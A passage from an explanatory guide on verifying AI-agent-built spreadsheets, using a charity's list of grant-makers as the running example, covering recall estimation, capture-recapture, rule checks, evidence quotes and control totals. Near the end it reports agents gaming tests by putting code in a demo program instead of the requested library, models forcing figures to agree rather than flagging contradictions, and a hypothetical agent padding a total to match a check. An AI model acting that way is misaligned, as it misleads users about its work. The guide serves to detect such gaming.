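Trials can also tolerate errors that the charity can't. They compare groups of patients, and *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* explains that random errors hardly bias the results of a large randomised trial. The charity uses each deadline by itself, so random errors in different deadlines don't cancel out.

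Trials therefore still check the most important data in full. The protocol of a current German-language pain study, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, requires checking all data on consent, eligibility, the main outcomes and side effects, and 20% of everything else. The equivalent for the charity is to check all 60 deadlines of the foundations it plans to approach and a random sample of the other cells.

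## How can missing rows be found?

Checking the rows in a table tests its precision but can't reveal missing rows, so the charity has to estimate recall from evidence outside the table.

### Correct answers that leave things out

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark from the company Surge AI, made up of 70 workplace requests about existing spreadsheets. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the requests as they would put them to a colleague, and each request comes with one complete Excel or CSV file. The files hold 2.18 million filled cells in total. Fifty-eight of the requests never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent has to work out where to look.

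An AI judge that can open the file grades each answer against 3 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, with 791 across all tasks. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. In 39 of the tasks, one criterion requires every item in a set and another forbids any item outside it.

The researchers tested 20 configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting), giving each five attempts per task and up to an hour per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed the most attempts, 38.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.1%, and the median was 19.3%. With only 70 tasks, the top score could easily be off by six points in either direction. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which collects the company's leaderboards, still shows the same 20 scores. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro appear in the page's other rankings but have no result on this benchmark.

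Users should expect higher pass rates than these on everyday questions, because each professional started from a kind of work where AI models had already failed them. The failures are more useful to the charity than the pass rates.

In one task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had to list the tenancies in a rent workbook that have a discount that is ending or a break clause that is still usable. Nine tenancies qualify. The model listed six, all correct, so its precision was 100% and its recall was 67%. The three it missed qualify only through break clauses, which are on a separate tab, where a filter hides one of them. A reviewer who checked only the six listed rows against the workbook would have found no errors.

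The request had two conditions, and all six tenancies in the answer met the one about discounts. If the agent had added a column with the reason for including each tenancy, every row would probably have had the same reason, and the user might have asked about break clauses. The charity can ask for such a column too. If it wants foundations that fund either youth work or sport, and no row lists sport as the reason, the agent may have searched only for youth work.

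An agent can also miss rows when all the evidence is in one place. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find the codes for housebound patients in a clinical study's data dictionary, and it returned three of the eight codes that the dictionary contains.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that look equally ready on the workbook's main status sheet. One point depended on who handles a pending certification, and the agent said the workbook didn't list that party. Another tab lists it and shows that only one of the two products is cleared.

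An agent that wrongly says data doesn't exist can do more harm than one that leaves the data out without comment, because a user who believes the claim will stop looking. But agents do have to report when data is missing. In 14 of the 70 tasks, a good answer must point out that a figure in the request is wrong or that the file can't answer part of the question.

A user can test such a claim by searching the workbook for a few likely words. Excel searches only the current sheet unless the user changes a setting, and a text search doesn't find words in pictures. In one equipment register, the label the request was about appears only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, and Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet.

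Garre and colleagues examined only four failed attempts in detail, so they can't say how many failures were omissions. Jeong measured precision and recall separately for lists built from the web, using part of the Korean benchmark. GPT-5.5 had a precision of 85% and a recall of 86% for the names in each set, so it missed about one name in seven. These are closed sets, such as the teams in a league. In WideSearch, where many lists are longer, recall was well below precision.

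### Comparing the number of rows with an outside total

The quickest test is to compare the number of rows with a count from somewhere else. Sometimes the request gives the number. One of Jeong's tasks asks for the winner in each of 17 provinces in two elections, so the table must have 17 × 2 = 34 rows. For a list of grant-makers, the count could come from an official register of charities, a directory that states how many entries it has, or a funders' network that publishes how many members it has.

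The charity should remove duplicates before it counts the rows, because repeated rows can offset missing ones in the total, as in the earlier example of a faulty join. Rows that don't belong can hide missing ones in the same way.

Comparing counts for each group can show where rows are missing, which a single overall count can't. If the register lists 90 grant-making charities in one district and the table has 52, while the other districts nearly match, the agent probably missed a local source or stopped early there. The charity can then send the agent back to that district. Smaller differences may mean little, because the register may include organisations that no longer make grants or use a different definition of the area.

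Even when the count matches, some of the names could be wrong. If the outside source also lists names, it is better to compare those, which software can do in seconds. Sums of money can be compared in the same way, as control totals.

### Listing where the agent looked

Garre and colleagues suggest that an agent should list every tab and embedded object in a workbook before it answers, compare its answer with each condition in the request, and then scan for every entry that fits. They note that a few lines of code can list all the tabs, comments, filters and images in a workbook. They didn't test whether such instructions raise the scores.

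An agent that loads a workbook with common data software may get the cell values but lose the colours, comments and drawings. In 21 of the 70 tasks, the answer depends on layout or on features like these. A user whose workbook marks cancelled orders in red should therefore mention the colour coding in the request.

For a workbook, the user can compare the agent's list with the tabs in the file, including hidden ones. A web search has no complete list of places to look, but some parts of the search do. If a directory has 15 pages of results and the agent opened 12 of them, according to the log, the charity knows that three are left. The charity can also ask for a small table with the districts as rows, the kinds of source as columns, and the number of foundations found in each cell. It can then search again wherever the count is zero, though some zeros may be correct.

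These lists should come from the software's log, since agents often leave files unopened without saying so. The log should also include the search terms. If the agent searched only for "foundation" and "trust", it may have missed organisations called a "fund" or "benevolent society".

A long log isn't evidence of a complete search. In Jeong's tests, the small model Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table, twice as many as GPT-5.5, but its F1 score for names was 32.4, compared with GPT-5.5's 92.8. Its score was low partly because it often failed to return a readable table.

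### Keeping back a list of known members

The charity can also test the agent with foundations the staff already know. Before the agent starts, the staff list 50 local grant-makers that meet the criteria, and they don't show the agent the list. Afterwards they count how many are in the table. If the agent found 45, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%.

If all 1,200 rows belong in the table, a recall of 90% means there are about 1,200 / 0.90 ≈ 1,333 local grant-makers, so the table is missing about 133. The range is wide, from about 40 to 335 missing rows, but the test takes only a few minutes once the list exists.

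Medical researchers use the same test on literature searches and call the result relative recall. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* started with 2,014 trials that earlier reviews had included, and found 1,456 of them in the medical database MEDLINE. It then tested three search filters, which are sets of terms meant to pick out trials. The filters retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of the known trials.

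The researchers in that study could find no MEDLINE entry for the other 558 trials, so even a perfect MEDLINE filter would have missed them. Similarly, if the charity's agent uses only one directory, a recall of 98% within that directory doesn't measure how many foundations it missed elsewhere. The best filter found every known trial in 86 of the 105 reviews, but ten of the 34 trials it missed came from a single review, so a good average can hide one topic, or one district, where the search fails.

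Real searches can do worse. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* examined nine reviews and found that their searches of two large databases retrieved 256 (85%) of the 302 studies they finally included. One review's search missed 14 of its 51 studies, although all 14 were in the databases. The reviewers must have found them another way.

The estimated recall depends on which names are on the list. Foundations that staff can name from memory are probably large and well known, so the agent will find them more easily than the rest and the estimate will be too high. Planted errors have the same weakness. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites a warning that defects planted in software are much easier to find than real ones.

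A better list includes grant-makers that are hard to find. The charity could ask neighbouring groups which small trusts have funded them, or look through the acknowledgements in local annual reports. The names shouldn't come from a source the agent is likely to use. If the charity shows the agent the names it missed to help it search for similar grant-makers, the next test will need new names, because the agent has already seen the old ones.

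### Estimating the total from two searches

Without a known list, the charity can have a second agent build its own table and compare the two. Suppose the second table has 1,150 foundations, and 1,080 of them are also in the first. The first table therefore contains 1,080 / 1,150, or 93.9%, of what the second search found. If it also contains 93.9% of all local grant-makers, the total is 1,200 / 0.939 ≈ 1,278. In general, if the searches find *N<sub>A</sub>* and *N<sub>B</sub>* items with *N<sub>AB</sub>* in common, the estimated total is

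*N* ≈ *N<sub>A</sub>* × *N<sub>B</sub>* / *N<sub>AB</sub>*

Biologists call this method capture and recapture because they catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) recounts that Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl.

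| | In the second table | Not in the second table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first table | 1,080 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Not in the first table | 70 | about 8 | about 78 |
| Total | 1,150 | about 128 | about 1,278 |

The first table lacks about 78 foundations, and the charity already has the names of 70 of them from the second table. Both searches missed an estimated eight more, calculated as 120 × 70 / 1,080.

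Webster and Kemp also derive a formula for the uncertainty, which here gives a standard deviation of about three foundations. They apply the method to a published literature review in which one author found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, with 171 in common. Together, the two found 271 different papers and probably missed about four more.

The estimate is much less precise when the two lists share few entries. For two lists with 323 and 101 entries and three in common, Webster and Kemp estimate a total of about 11,000, with a standard deviation of more than 7,600. An overlap that small shows that both lists are far from complete, but little else.

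The charity first has to match the two tables carefully. If 20 foundations appear under different names in the two tables and nobody notices, the overlap falls from 1,080 to 1,060, and the estimated number missing from the first table rises from 78 to 102. Matching by charity number avoids most of these missed matches. Rows that don't belong also inflate the estimate, because the two agents are unlikely to have added the same wrong rows.

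### When both searches miss the same cases

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that a foundation missing from one table is no more likely than other foundations to be missing from the second table. It also assumes that all foundations are about equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful here, because a village trust without a website is hard for any agent to find.

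Suppose there are 1,400 local grant-makers, 1,100 of them easy to find and 300 hard. Each search finds 98% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Easy to find | Hard to find | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,100 | 300 | 1,400 |
| Found by each search | 1,078 | 120 | 1,198 |
| Found by both searches | 1,056 | 48 | 1,104 |
| Estimated total | 1,100 | 300 | 1,300 |

The estimate for all foundations together is 1,198 × 1,198 / 1,104, or about 1,300, which is 100 too low. By this estimate, eight foundations were missed by both searches, as in the charity's example, but the actual number is 108. If the hard ones were impossible to find, the two tables would overlap almost perfectly and the estimate would leave out all 300 of them.

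*On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that lists in public health and demography often overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimated total too low. Webster and Kemp give the same warning about hard-to-find items, but argue that a lower limit on the number missed is better than no estimate.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents (two versions of each of four originals) whose defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA had separately looked for defects in the documents, and the researchers compared the resulting estimates with the real totals. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with few inspectors. With fewer than four,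 no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low.

Two of the same researchers were more positive in a later study. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections by two people under 48 sets of conditions. They asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again. The best version was one by Chapman, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result:

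*N* ≈ (*N<sub>A</sub>* + 1) × (*N<sub>B</sub>* + 1) / (*N<sub>AB</sub>* + 1) − 1

It led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. For the charity's numbers, it also gives 1,278, because the correction matters only for small counts.

The two studies are compatible, because an estimate from two searches may be too rough to report as the number of missing foundations but good enough to show that another search is worthwhile. The charity should search again if the estimate is high, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few foundations are missing.

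More complicated models don't remove the uncertainty. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how researchers used two statistical models to estimate how many articles were missing from each of two literature reviews. The estimates were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

Estimating each group separately can help. In the example above, the estimate for the hard group alone is 120 × 120 / 48 = 300, which is correct. Briand and colleagues cite a simulation in which grouping defects this way improved the estimates. The charity could separate foundations with a website from those without one. This works only if, within each group, the searches are independent and find enough foundations to compare.

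The charity can also make the searches more different. Running the same agent twice with the same request works least well, because both runs will tend to use the same words and stop at the same places. It would be better for one agent to search the web for funders while another reads the accounts of local charities to see who gave them money. A trust with no website can still appear in the accounts of the groups it funds. The second agent must not see the first table, because it might copy names, which would make the estimate too low, or avoid them, which would make it too high.

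### Sampling what the agent rejected

An agent often finds far more candidates than it keeps. Suppose it collected 5,000 organisations, kept 1,200 and rejected 3,800 because they seemed too far away, made no grants or had closed. Some of the missing foundations may be among those 3,800.

Lawyers face the same problem when software sorts a company's documents for a lawsuit and sets aside those that seem irrelevant. They can't read all the discarded documents, so they draw a random sample and count how many are relevant. They call this an elusion test, and its result is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant.

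The charity can do the same with its rejected candidates. Suppose a volunteer checks 200 of them at random and finds that four should have been in the table. That 2% rate implies about 76 wrongly rejected foundations among the 3,800. The 95% range is 0.5% to 5%, or about 21 to 192 foundations. At one minute per candidate, the check takes three hours and 20 minutes.

The percentage alone can mislead, because rejected candidates usually far outnumber the rows in the table. If the agent had rejected 38,000 candidates, the same 2% would mean 760 missing foundations, more than half as many as the table contains. Even if all 200 rejections in a sample were correct, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.5%, or 57 of the 3,800.

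This test is only possible if the charity asks for the rejected candidates before the agent starts. The agent should save each one with its address and the reason for rejecting it. The volunteer can then check a few candidates rejected for each reason, because one misunderstanding can affect a whole group. For example, the agent may have rejected every national foundation as "not local", including those with a programme for the charity's town. The volunteer should also check some candidates rejected as duplicates, since the agent may have merged two different St John's Trusts into one.

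The sample doesn't cover foundations that never became candidates. *Modular literature review* shows that items can be lost at either stage. To test a review's completeness, the researchers ran 29 extra searches and found four records they would probably have missed otherwise. Someone had wrongly rejected one after reading its title and abstract. The researchers could not explain why their search had missed another, an entry for a study still under way.

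Recall for the finished table is the recall of the two stages multiplied together. If 90% of the local grant-makers became candidates and the agent kept 94% of those, the table contains about 85% of the local grant-makers. The charity can use the list of known foundations to see which stage needs work. If five of the 50 are missing from the table, it can look for them among the rejected candidates. Any it finds there point to a problem with the agent's criteria, and the rest point to a problem with its search.

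## Which checks can software run on every row?

A program can test all 9,600 cells in the charity's table in seconds, while a person can compare only a small part of the table with its sources. The program can't determine whether a plausible value is true, but it finds many errors of form and some of substance, which gives the volunteer a short list of rows to look at first. The simplest checks should run first, because sums and comparisons are unreliable while a column still mixes numbers with text.

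### Types, ranges and allowed values

The charity can start with a few rules for single fields. Each rule accepts NOT FOUND or NOT OPENED in place of a value, and a separate rule flags every blank field.

| Field | Rule | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity number | Six or seven digits | A number with two digits missing | The number of another trust |
| Area covered | A district on the charity's list | "Nothern" for "Northern" | The wrong district from the list |
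| Causes funded | One or more of ten agreed categories | "Various" | Sport for a foundation that funds only music |
| Largest grant | A number from £50 to £5 million | "£5k" stored as text | £5,000 instead of £50,000 |
| Total given last year | A number above zero | A zero in place of a missing amount | The total for the year before |
| Next deadline | A date in the next 18 months | A deadline from 2019 | An invented date next March |
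| Contact address | Ends in a valid postcode | An address cut off after the street | The address of another trust |

These rules should run on the file after the charity's spreadsheet program has opened and saved it, because the program may have converted some values.

A list of allowed values can also prevent errors if the agent has it from the start. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test by Digits, a company that sells AI bookkeeping, on 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of the 19 general models chose the right category for more than 70% of the transactions. Digits' own system, which blocked any category missing from the client's list of accounts, did better. However, Digits was testing its own product, and an agent can still choose the wrong category from the list.

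When a value fails a rule, the simplest response is to have the agent try again. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal references from court judgments. A program tests the AI's output against a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and values, and sends the judgment back through the model until the output passes. Retrying is harmless when the fault is a missing bracket, but riskier when the fault is in a deadline, because an agent that has to produce a valid date may invent one. The charity should look at the values that changed between attempts.

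### Duplicates and rules between fields

Each row needs a key, a value that identifies only that row. Names make poor keys because "Smith Trust" and "The Smith Trust" may be the same foundation. Similarly, the system for court judgments matches references to laws by number and year because people abbreviate the names of laws in many ways.

If the charity numbers are in column B, the formula =COUNTIF(B:B,B2)>1 marks any number that occurs more than once. It misses a duplicate if the agent mistyped one of the two numbers, so a second test should check for repeated postcodes. Rows without a charity number need to be compared by name and address.

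Rules that compare fields can catch values that look fine separately. In the earlier example of a directory with figures in thousands, a foundation that gave £50,000 is recorded as giving a total of £50. That passes a check for numbers above zero, but it fails a rule that the total must be at least as large as the largest grant, which was £5,000. If the largest grant came from the same directory, both figures would be a thousand times too small and the row would pass.

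A stronger test compares each row with an outside figure. The official register for England and Wales gives each charity's yearly spending, which software can look up by charity number. If the table shows that a foundation gave £4.8 million in a year when it spent £480,000, the grants figure is almost certainly wrong. If the foundation spent £52,000 and the table shows £50 in grants, the row also needs checking. The test misses a row that describes the wrong St John's Trust throughout, because that trust's grants will fit its own spending.

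A row can break a rule and still be correct. For example, a foundation may offer grants of up to £50,000 even though it gave only £30,000 last year. If the rules are too strict, the volunteer will spend hours checking correct rows and may start to ignore the warnings.

An agent can write the rules, but someone has to read them. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) had four coding agents write checks for 291 tasks from written specifications. None wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification. Most of the missed violations stayed undetected even when the researchers supplied test cases known to expose them. Reading ten rules takes a few minutes and can also show how the agent interpreted ambiguous terms such as "last year".

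### Control totals

A control total tests many rows at once. *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problem*, an article from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, lists some equations that accounts must satisfy. For example, totals must equal the sum of their parts, and an opening balance plus all movements must equal the closing balance.

Suppose the charity has an agent turn a bank statement into a spreadsheet. The statement opens at £2,310 and closes at £1,870, so the transactions in the spreadsheet must add up to −£440. Public Accountant lists dropped rows, transposed digits and missing minus signs as typical errors in such conversions, and each would change the sum.

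The size of the difference often points to the cause:

- A missing or repeated row changes the sum by exactly that row's amount.
- A lost minus sign changes it by twice the amount.
- Two neighbouring digits in the wrong order change it by a multiple of 9. For example, £4,500 in place of £5,400 makes a difference of £900.

The last clue is weak, since about one whole number in nine is a multiple of 9 anyway.

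A control total doesn't reveal errors that cancel each other or values in the wrong rows. If the agent swaps the grants of two foundations, the sum stays the same. Totals for small groups of rows miss fewer of these errors. There may be no published total for all local grants, but a directory or annual report often prints a total for the grants it lists, and the charity can compare that with the sum of the rows taken from it.

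A formula should compute the table's total for this comparison, because a total that the agent writes itself is less reliable than its rows. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had six AI models produce accounting entries and a balance sheet from the invoices, bank statements and contracts of invented businesses. They also had a program compute a balance sheet from each model's entries. For four of the six models, the computed balance sheet was correct more often than the one the model wrote, by 26 to 41 percentage points. For DeepSeek Chat, the computed balance sheet was correct 47% of the time and the model's own 7%.

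### Recalculating the formulas

A workbook can store a formula together with an old result, so the number on the screen may be out of date. Recalculating the workbook updates the results and exposes broken formulas. Poeltl and colleagues found workbooks whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors when recalculated. Software can then list all error codes, along with any typed number in a column that should contain formulas.

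The charity can test a total by adding £1,000 to the last row. If the total doesn't rise by £1,000, either the formula stops too early or the agent typed in the total instead of using a formula. The charity should undo the change after the test.

Some agents recalculate their workbooks before delivery. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a study of financial models built by agents, found signs of this in 41% of 1,011 completed runs. Agents that recalculated in at least half of their runs failed the balance-sheet test in 22.6% of completed tasks, compared with 32.2% for the other agents. This is a correlation, and the agents that recalculated more often may also be better in other ways.

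Claude Sonnet 5 recalculated every time and still failed the test in 40% of its tasks. In one run, its own check row showed a gap that grew to 60,591 million by the last forecast column. The model was still looking for the cause when its budget ran out, and it delivered the workbook with the gap. The charity has to look at the result of each check, since a check that ran may have failed.

### Comparing the file with the original

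When an agent edits an existing table, software can show that everything else stayed the same. Suppose the charity asks for new deadlines and keeps a copy of the old file. A program matches the rows of the two files by charity number and compares the other seven columns. If it finds no difference in those 8,400 cells, the volunteer only has to check the deadlines. If the agent changed 37 deadlines, the program can list the old and new dates side by side.

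The comparison should not rely on row positions, because the agent may have sorted the table. In Excel, the EXACT function also detects changes in capitalization, which the equals sign does not.

This is worth doing even after a small request. *SpreadsheetBench 2* describes an agent that should have changed the colour of a number but instead changed its value from −0.3 to 0.3. In another case, an agent filled empty cells that existing formulas treated as zero, so those formulas gave wrong results although nobody had edited them. A program should therefore compare the calculated results as well as the formulas. Colours and comments need a separate comparison.

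The equivalent check for a converted document is to turn the table back into the source's format. A script could rebuild the lines of the regional directory from the table and compare them with the originals, much as Laban and colleagues reversed each edit to measure the damage. This would reveal missing lines and changed digits, but it tests only whether the values survived. If the directory lists 50 for £50,000 and the table has £50, converting back gives 50 again, and the check misses the wrong unit. The script must also work from the table alone, because an agent with access to the original could copy its lines.

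### Code instead of retyping

When an agent converts a document with a program, the program treats all lines with the same layout the same way, so its mistakes follow a pattern. The charity can test the program on a few lines of each layout, including the unusual ones, and run it again when next year's directory comes out.

Retyping gives no such assurance, because the model produces each value anew. If it miscopied one value in 1,000, the 9,600 cells would contain about ten errors with no common cause, and a random sample of 100 cells would have only a 10% chance of including any of them. To find them all, someone would have to compare every value with its source.

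*Public Accountant* similarly argues that models that write and run code can do exact arithmetic in steps that anyone can repeat. Tumpati and colleagues' results support this, since a program added up the models' entries better than most of the models did.

Using code does not always help. Waite's agent wrote a script that lost real salary figures, and the models that Laban and colleagues tested did no better with tools for running code. A program also can't process the amounts on a scanned receipt until a model has read them.

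A test of the code shows only that it works on layouts like those in the test. The program should count the lines it reads, the rows it writes and the lines it rejects. The rows written plus the lines rejected should equal the lines read. The charity should also check that the values come from the document and are not invented, as the bill figures were in the study by Wang and colleagues. To do this, someone can change one amount in a copy of the source and run the program again. The same amount should change in the table.

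### The evidence column

Checks on the table itself can't show whether a value is true, so the next step is to link each value to its source. An evidence column holds the source's address and the exact words that support the value. For a yearly total, that might be the address of an annual report and the words "grants awarded in the year to 31 March 2026: £48,217". Eight fields would need eight evidence columns, so the charity may want evidence only for the totals and deadlines.

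A program can open each address, extract the text and search for the quoted words. It should report whether it found the words, didn't find them, or couldn't open the page.

Small differences in form cause many false alarms. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotes in a database of plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word. More than a third of the misses came from one field whose evidence was in another part of the database. Others occurred because the database stored quotation marks differently.

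*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts three kinds of match: an exact quote; a quote that differs only in capitals, symbols or other formatting; and a quote that leaves out words in the middle and marks the gap with an ellipsis.

A looser check accepts any quote that is similar enough to the source. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) required 80% similarity and flagged 7.7% of the quotes. The share fell to 1.4% when the researchers left out text that explained tables and figures, so most of the flags were for material that is hard to extract from a PDF.

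Matching text by similarity can miss a wrong number, because the sentences "The trustees gave grants totalling £50,000 in 2025" and "The trustees gave grants totalling £5,000 in 2025" are 99% alike. The charity can tolerate differences in spacing and punctuation, but the digits must match exactly. A second test should confirm that the value in the cell occurs in the quote.

A real quote may support only part of a claim in the table. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and back each claim with a quote. Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. In one case, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote mentioned only the aspirin, not the week. An AI judge assessed whether the quotes supported the claims, and it agreed well with two human annotators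 on a sample of 70 cases.

The missing support was usually available. When the researchers searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Asking models for quotes that cover every point of a claim also helped most of them.

A table cell contains less information than a medical sentence, but "£48,217" in the total column still refers to a particular foundation, year and kind of payment. The charity can ask for a quote that includes all three, or for a quote along with the page or table heading.

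Asking for better citations may not be enough when the agent has many similar documents. In *FinBalance*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it got the account and amount right. A stronger instruction about citations lowered that share by only 1.4 points, while giving the model only the relevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points. The charity can similarly give its agent one foundation's documents at a time.

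### Real numbers from the wrong place

Searching the source for a number is a weak test if most wrong numbers also appear there. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied scientific papers that AI agents had written about their own computer experiments. The agents' files were public, so the researchers could trace the numbers in the papers to the recorded results. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors.

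| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but from the wrong source | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but stood for something other than what the paper said. The share was 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. Some papers gave a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the average of several. One reported a multiplier of 1.57, which appeared in the files only as a time of 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers were not in the files, but they were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it.

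A test of whether a number occurred anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. The charity would have the same problem with a round figure such as £5,000, which appears on many pages, but less so with a more distinctive one such as £48,217.

The researchers' stricter checker also uses the words around a number. For each matching entry in the files, it calculates a score:

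score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

*C* is the set of words near the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label and file name. The top of the fraction is the number of words the two sets share, and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number of different words in the two sets combined. The score is higher when the sets share a larger proportion of their words.

Suppose the charity's table says that the Smith Trust gave £48,217 in 2025, so *C* is {Smith, Trust, total, given, 2025}. The same number might occur in three places:

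| Words with the number in the source | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, Trust, report, 2025, total, grants, given | 5 | 0.85 |
| Smith, Trust, report, 2024, total, grants, given | 4 | 0.63 |
| Jones, Trust, report, 2025, staff, costs | 2 | 0.30 |

Another trust's staff costs score low, but last year's report still scores fairly high because it differs by only one word. For the charity, the check should therefore require the correct year separately.

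To test whether the match could be a coincidence, the checker then repeats the search with ten nearby values, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The checker certifies a number only if its score reaches a threshold (0.12 in the study) and beats the scores of all ten decoys.

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%, with a 95% range of 84% to 97%) were traceable. This result was mostly due to the word score. The decoy test mainly helped with values that were wrong by construction, reducing the share that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

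However, the checker certified only 23% of the claims. People could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other. The checker often missed a correct number because the sentence contained several figures, which weakened the match, or because a different entry scored higher. A person therefore still has to check any claim marked "not verified". A charity that deleted every unverified total would probably delete more right values than wrong ones.

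The 92% also depends on the share of numbers that were wrong to begin with, about a quarter in the labelled sample. The checker certified 78 of the 158 traceable numbers and 7 of the 53 unsupported ones. At those rates, if only 10% of a table's values were wrong, about 97% of the certified values would be right.

All the papers came from one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team. A checker for web pages would also need its own threshold. The program at first counted the agent's own finished paper as evidence, until the researchers corrected it. The charity should likewise exclude the agent's notes and summaries from the evidence, because a number in them may have no other source.

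Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that agents would avoid most of these errors if they inserted values directly from the result files instead of retyping them, but they did not test this.

### Accounts that have to balance

Bookkeeping is a good test of software checks because its equations are strict and each month builds on the last. In 2025, Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, in which AI models closed a real software company's books each month for a year. A qualified accountant's figures served as the standard. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models were usually within 1% of those figures after the first month. Later, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

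Each month opens with the previous month's closing balances, so an uncorrected error stays in the books. The models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then had difficulty correcting the entries. As errors built up, the models stopped trying to correct them.

Those models are now old, but newer ones also have trouble getting every figure right. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 month-end tasks at ten simulated companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria on a typical attempt. Every model tried each task eight times. No model solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once, and none solved more than 2.6% all eight times. In some failed attempts, the model found a discrepancy early but left it out of its final entry.

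Tumpati and colleagues tested what happens when a model gets feedback that its figures don't agree. A program added up the model's entries, compared the result with the model's balance sheet, and returned the differences without revealing the right answer. After one revision, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models.

However, the feedback made some models worse at identifying contradictions. In some cases, the documents contradicted each other, and the right response was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. With the feedback, the share of these cases in which the model identified the right contradiction fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 points for Qwen 3 235B. It fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, which could be chance. The researchers explain that the differences pushed the models towards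 making the figures agree when they should have questioned the documents.

The charity should therefore let its agent report failure. It can ask for a line called "unexplained difference" and tell the agent not to change any value without a source.

### Satisfying the check without doing the work

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows how far work that passes a check can be from what was requested. The Microsoft researchers had two coding agents rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call. The researchers checked the library's behaviour with 222 tests, run through a small demonstration program. In some runs the agents could use the tests while they worked, but saw only the tests' names and results.

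Without access to the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, however, the agent had put at least one of the four main functions directly into the demonstration program, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the unused code, the score stayed the same.

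The study covers one task and 18 runs, so it can't show how common this is. The tests were fair and the instructions plainly called for a reusable library, but reusability didn't affect the score.

The agent could take similar shortcuts with the charity's table. Suppose it knows that foundations in one district gave £4.1 million, and its rows add up to £3.8 million. The control total will match whether the agent finds the missing £300,000 or just adds that amount to one foundation's total.

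Even when an agent takes no shortcuts, the checks it can see cover only part of what matters. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. More rounds of correction wouldn't have helped, because the agent had no failed tests to work from.

### Checks that the agent doesn't control

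*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes rules for separating an agent's work from the evidence used to check it. Under these rules, the agent's own tests are never sufficient evidence, and the other tests are hidden from the agent. If its work fails a hidden test, the agent sees an example of the failure but not the test itself. The checker only reports faults, and the agent fixes them.

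Their experiment gives some support for the first rule. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct programs the agents had written. Tests from an AI that had not seen the original work caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, though a few of the new tests were wrong.

The charity can follow these rules with ordinary tools. It keeps its checks in a separate workbook that the agent can't open, and it runs them itself after delivery. If row 418 fails, the charity tells the agent that the total exceeds the foundation's yearly spending, but doesn't say which value would pass.

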